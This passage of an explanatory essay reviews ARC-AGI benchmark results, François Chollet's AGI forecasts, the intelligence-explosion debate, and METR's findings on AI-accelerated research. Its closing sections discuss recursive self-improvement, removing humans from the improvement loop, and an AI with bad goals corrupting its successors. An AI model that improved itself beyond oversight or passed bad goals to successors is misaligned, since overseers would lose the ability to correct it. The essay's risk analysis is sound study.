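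Ndea can still argue that this is a very expensive way to get there. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. The founders' definition of AGI requires learning as efficiently as a human, and price is one sign of how far a system falls short, although AI prices tend to fall.

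### What small systems can do

The annual contest gives better evidence about efficiency, because the winning systems have to run offline and their code is open. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. Four teams passed the 85% threshold. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Chen came second.

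Chen's result shows that solving these puzzles no longer takes a frontier company's computing budget. It is not yet clear whether Ndea's preferred method is responsible. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's overall progress, but does not explain how much Chen's system relied on each. A system that relied mainly on training a network on artificial puzzles would support a very different conclusion from one that relied on program search.

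Tufa Labs entered one of the three winning agents at an earlier milestone of the ARC-AGI-3 contest. According to ARC Prize, the agent ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, and wrote code to help it play, while the other two winners had a model pick each action. Tufa Labs said its gains came from better base models and from letting the model use images as well as text, so the result is weaker evidence for program synthesis than the agent's use of code might suggest. Hand-made tools hurt performance. These findings fit the view that researchers should improve the general model and let it decide when a program would be useful.

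The winning entry in the contest's paper track, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, is similar in spirit. It gives a model a complete history of what it has seen and done, and lets it search that history with code. A much smaller system is more encouraging for Ndea's ideas about efficiency. This model, trained from scratch, has only 76 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as NVARC's, and scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. NVARC scored 24.03%, but on a different set of puzzles. The small model still learned by adjusting weights, so its result supports small systems, not necessarily symbolic ones.

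AlexNot is the purest test of symbolic methods because it has no neural network. Case and Danger built it to see how far such a system could go on ARC-AGI-2, and they describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the examples. It searches by evolution, changing candidate programs and keeping the better ones, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. Evolution does the job that gradient descent does in a neural network and that symbolic descent is supposed to do for Ndea.

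AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. NVARC cost more than 5,000 times as much per puzzle. Case and Danger then combined the two systems and reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This result suggests that symbolic search can solve some puzzles that a neural network misses, which is the basic argument for Ndea's original plan.

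But 13.33% is far below 91.25%, and some of AlexNot's efficiency comes from hand-written knowledge of things like shapes and movement in its pattern detectors, which would count as priors under Chollet's formula. It is harder to tell whether AlexNot would keep its cost advantage on longer programs, because the number of candidates grows very quickly with program length.

Case and Danger also tried a second version of the approach outside puzzles, where it rediscovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from small, noisy sets of measurements. This partly addresses the worry that compression only works on clean grids. But rediscovery is an easier test than discovery, because researchers already know that a short equation exists. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

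### The founders' response

Chollet and Knoop reviewed the foundation's September report on Astra before publication, so it is a reasonable guide to their view of the result. The report calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, and says Astra met the benchmark's central challenge of building a model of an unfamiliar world and using it to reach a goal. It does not accept that Astra is AGI. The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and its report stresses that, unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and clear endings.

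This is a fair limit on what the games can show, but the result fits poorly with an argument the foundation made in April. It said that reasoning models work only where their training covers the subject and their answers can be checked exactly. The games meet the second condition, since a level ends when the player wins. However, their designers worked hard to make them unlike anything a model would know. The foundation could reply that developers trained on large numbers of similar games, as it suspects they did with the grid puzzles, but its report on Astra offers no evidence of such training.

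The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. According to Faisal, the organisers want to test an "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. They say current AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and cite a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. That leaves a rather narrow gap, because a proof that difficult would normally need new ideas as well as persistence. It may be hard to design a test that separates the two.

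Replacing a benchmark that machines have beaten is honest, and the foundation openly describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target. But a remaining gap does not show that program synthesis will close it, and general-purpose models have closed the previous gaps faster than the founders expected.

Ndea has not reported a score on any version of ARC-AGI. It may have a good reason, since its founders run the benchmark and a high score would invite suspicion. It could still publish results and code for the public puzzles, as Case and Danger did, and let others run the system on puzzles Ndea has never seen.

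## The founders on AGI timelines, intelligence explosion and AI risk

Chollet now expects AGI in around five years. He moved his forecast earlier while large neural models were progressing rapidly, although he is building a different kind of system. But he has argued since 2012 that a self-improving AI would slow down rather than cause an intelligence explosion. In the founders' long 2024 interview, Knoop spoke mainly about the benchmark and open research.

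### When the founders expect AGI

Chollet used to put AGI roughly ten years away. In August 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "five-ish" years away, because AI systems had begun to adapt to new problems at test time. In March 2026 he said 2030 or the early 2030s, citing the rate of progress and the amount of investment. Five years from August 2025 is also 2030, so his estimate hardly changed. The newer reason is weaker by his own standards, since he thinks most of the investment is going into the wrong method.

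The change in 2025 fits a test Chollet had set himself. In June 2024, in Patel's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of them adapting on the fly to truly new tasks. He was also "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% on his puzzles within a year. OpenAI's o3 did so six months later using a lot of computing power, though Chollet could reply that o3 worked differently from the models he had in mind. He also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years, which can't be checked until 2029.

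Knoop gave no date for AGI in that interview, predicting only that the ARC contest would take years to win. He quoted a former colleague's line that "the longer it takes, the longer it takes". He was about right for small systems running offline, as four teams passed the 85% threshold in December 2026, on the second version of the puzzles. He was much too cautious about the largest commercial models.

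Old remarks by Chollet still circulate as if they were new. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated Chollet's comment that OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet said this in the 2024 interview, so it is not a response to the ARC-AGI-3 results of September 2026.

His forecast is about when anyone will build AGI, not whether Ndea will. If AGI is likely by the early 2030s and Ndea's chance of building it is low, somebody else will probably build it first.

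### The 2017 essay and its critics

The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later coined the term "seed AI" for the first machine in such a chain. Chollet rejected Good's idea in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

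Chollet's first premise was that all intelligence is specialised. He argued that a human brain is built for a human body and a human life, and would probably not survive long in an octopus's body. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only a small, orderly part of all possible problems. He used a coin of unknown bias as an example. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

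$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any tosses, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half for heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two thirds. A rule that always gives 73% does slightly better on a coin with exactly that bias, but worse on most others. Laplace's rule is therefore more general, even though it has no advantage on a fair coin. A person is more general still, because they would notice a strict alternation of heads and tails, which Laplace's rule treats as a fair coin.

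Chollet seems to have moved towards this position. In 2017 he wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, but in 2024 he told Patel that humans have it, and described it as the ability to master any skill quickly from very little data. The two statements are compatible if "general" means broad within the world people live in. But then the first premise puts little limit on AI, since Ndea is trying to build a machine with that breadth.

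Chollet's second premise was that a mind can do only what its surroundings allow. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop normal human abilities, and people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world. He argued that most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions. In his view, it took a whole civilisation to create AI, so one AI could not design a better AI alone, just as one person could not.

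Yudkowsky answered that people are too alike to show what is possible. The cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but that was no evidence about whether humans could reach the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. The example is less persuasive for science, because AlphaGo Zero could quickly play millions of games inside a computer, with exact rules, whereas a drug trial takes years. Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience, but not that it needs enough to slow it down much. The need for experience probably slows progress more in some fields than in others, and AI research is among the less affected because many of its experiments are just programs.

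The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet, in a post on his own blog, that intelligence alone rarely explains why certain individuals changed history. But he pointed out that a large and fast enough simulated population of average people would still speed up discovery. This may be the better reply, because Barak accepts that the important thinking happens at the level of civilisations. A company can run many copies of a model at once and give them the books and tools Chollet had in mind.

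### Does self-improvement run into bottlenecks?

The third premise matters most for forecasting. Chollet observed that self-reinforcing processes are common, such as manufacturing robots helping to make better robots and invested money earning more money to invest. But he thought they produce linear or S-shaped growth in practice, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. His main example was science, which he said has progressed at a steady rate despite an enormous increase in scientists, papers and computing power.

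Yudkowsky said that a graph of world GDP refutes the general claim. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looked linear, but blamed human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified agent. Barak thought science was instead accelerating, because researchers keep using discoveries to make better tools. The philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* supports Chollet on this point. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper, AI may be held back by components that cannot improve quickly and by the physical difficulty of making better chips. The summary also cites research by Thompson and colleagues (2022) in which exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains.

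Part of this dispute is about units. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and an extra 120 points about doubles the odds of beating a given opponent. If a program gains 120 points every year, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. "Science is linear" has the same problem, because there is no agreed unit of understanding.

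Chollet did once write his argument down as mathematics. In *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), he imagined an AI that studies AI and uses each discovery to work faster. He assumed that each discovery is worth less than the previous one by a constant factor $f$, greater than 1. The total value of all its discoveries is then at most

$$\frac{K}{f}+\frac{K}{f^2}+\frac{K}{f^3}+\dots=\frac{K}{f-1}$$

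where $K$ sets the scale. If $K$ is 1 and each discovery is worth half as much as the last, the total never exceeds 1, however long the AI works. Its speed depends on what it has discovered, so that levels off too, and progress fades towards zero.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the constant factor. Chollet supported it with a simulation in which researchers arrive one after another and choose from a fixed pool of discoveries of random value and difficulty. The first researcher averaged 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. These drops of 61% and then 21% do not show the constant factor he needed. He admitted that he had no data, though he later added a note pointing readers to a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen.

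Ord works out what an explosion would require. Suppose that AI improves in separate rounds, each taking a certain time and adding a certain amount of capability. Capability goes to infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

- The times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

The gains can even shrink. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would then be enough, because their sum has no upper limit. Chollet's model meets neither condition, because its gains shrink too quickly and the time per round settles at a fixed value.

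But Ord does not expect real AI to meet the first condition either. Training a model or building a chip factory takes time, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the whole cycle indefinitely. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as machines took over the work, continue for a while at a fast exponential rate, and then level off. Chollet allowed for something similar in 2012, when he wrote that early progress could look exponential if there were enough big discoveries to make. So both men expect a ceiling, but they disagree in practice about how far above human ability it lies, which can't be determined from either of their models.

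### What METR's measurements show

The best recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updates METR's estimates of AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update showed that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

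Measured in hours, this trend is clearly not linear. But it does not refute Chollet's model, because investment in AI has also been growing fast, and he said in 2012 that a fast enough increase in resources could produce faster-than-linear progress. The trend also does not show how much of the improvement came from AI helping to build AI.

Ord also thinks that time horizons are a poor gauge of an intelligence explosion. A model's horizon would become infinite if it did the benchmark's kinds of tasks with perfect reliability, even if it still lacked efficient learning or creativity, the abilities Chollet cares about. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. That suggests a possible bottleneck, since deciding what to measure is part of research.

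A separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), addressed self-improvement more directly. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main result was that well-defined tasks progressed about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

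The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

If the result is even roughly right, it contradicts Chollet's statement in the 2017 essay that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". If adding machine labour speeds up the process, a shortage of brainpower was holding it back. The broader third premise still stands, because a bottleneck can appear later. Davidson (2026) draws this distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks and brings full automation of AI research closer. But he still finds it plausible that a shortage of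 computing power for experiments will slow progress, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

### A century of science in ten years

Chollet's scepticism seems to clash with Ndea's ambitions, which sound a lot like what he called impossible in 2017. The lab hopes to compress a century of scientific progress into as little as ten years and to remove humans from the system's improvement loop.

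On a narrow reading, there is no contradiction. Making a century of progress in ten years requires a tenfold speed-up, but progress can be ten times faster and still linear, so Ndea could succeed completely without an intelligence explosion.

But Chollet's essay also claimed that "better brains" would not qualitatively change civilisation's self-improvement, any more than earlier technologies had. A technology that could do a hundred years of science in ten would seem to be an exception. If bottlenecks elsewhere cancel out most gains in intelligence, as he argued, they should also hold back Ndea's planned factory for scientific advancement.

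Chollet's 2012 essay, written long before Ndea existed, contains two possible answers. One is to work on new paradigms instead of small discoveries within an old one. He made a similar point to Patel in 2024, claiming that AI had advanced faster around 2015, with about a thousandth as many people, because they explored more directions. But he had also argued in 2012 that new paradigms get harder to find, just as discoveries do, so this answer still implies linear progress.

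The other answer is more promising. In Chollet's model, science progresses steadily because the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially, so faster growth could speed up progress. Automated researchers could provide that growth if computing power kept up. This would reconcile Ndea's goal with his mathematics, but he would have to accept much of what Barak said in 2017.

### Risk and openness

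Chollet worries mostly about what people will do with AI. In his 2018 essay "What worries me about AI", he warned that companies and governments could use it to manipulate behaviour on a large scale. A social network chooses what its users see and records how they react, so an algorithm could learn which posts shift a particular person's opinions and keep supplying them. He wanted users to control what such algorithms optimise for. This danger does not require AGI, so it is consistent with his dismissal of an intelligence explosion.

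In the 2024 interview, both founders worried that AGI was arriving too slowly, and neither discussed the possibility that it could be catastrophic. Knoop complained to Patel that OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing technical details of their best models, although open research had produced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He saw this as a bet that a few labs would find the next breakthrough alone, and he thought open communities had a better record. Chollet added that "if there's no sharing, there's no progress". The ARC Prize followed the same principle by requiring winners to put their solutions in the public domain. Ndea has been less open so far, since it has not published the algorithm for symbolic descent.

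Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has an obvious commercial reason to withhold such information. But if AGI is dangerous, sharing every advance would help careless developers as much as careful ones.

The case for catastrophic risk does not depend on the kind of intelligence explosion Chollet disputes. Ord points out that speeding up AI research tenfold, without changing the shape of the progress curve, would produce a decade of progress each year. Safety research and public debate might not keep up. Larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from each model's problems, and a single AI with bad goals could corrupt all its successors. Ndea aims for the same tenfold speedup in science. If it achieved this partly by automating AI research,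 Chollet's arguments about linear growth would offer little reassurance.

Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2017 that a process can have limits and still be deadly, just as a supernova is deadly without being infinitely hot. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says METR's findings could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that at such a speed it would probably kill everyone, though he accepts that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. The measurements do not establish that outcome. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

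Barak shared Chollet's doubts about superintelligence and disliked comparing computers to a new species, but still thought there was a real chance that people would create a technology that eventually destroys them.

If Ndea's approach worked, it would bring its own risks. An AGI with a small core that learned from little data might run on ordinary hardware, and anyone with a copy could use it. Limiting access to huge data centres would do little to control it. A useful safety policy would therefore have to cover when the lab would withhold a result, which is hard to reconcile with the founders' 2024 position on sharing.

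Symbolic programs have a potential advantage in that people can read them more easily than a neural network's weights, so an inspector might spot a harmful rule before the program runs. But long programs are also hard to understand, and having people check them would slow down a system designed to improve without human help.
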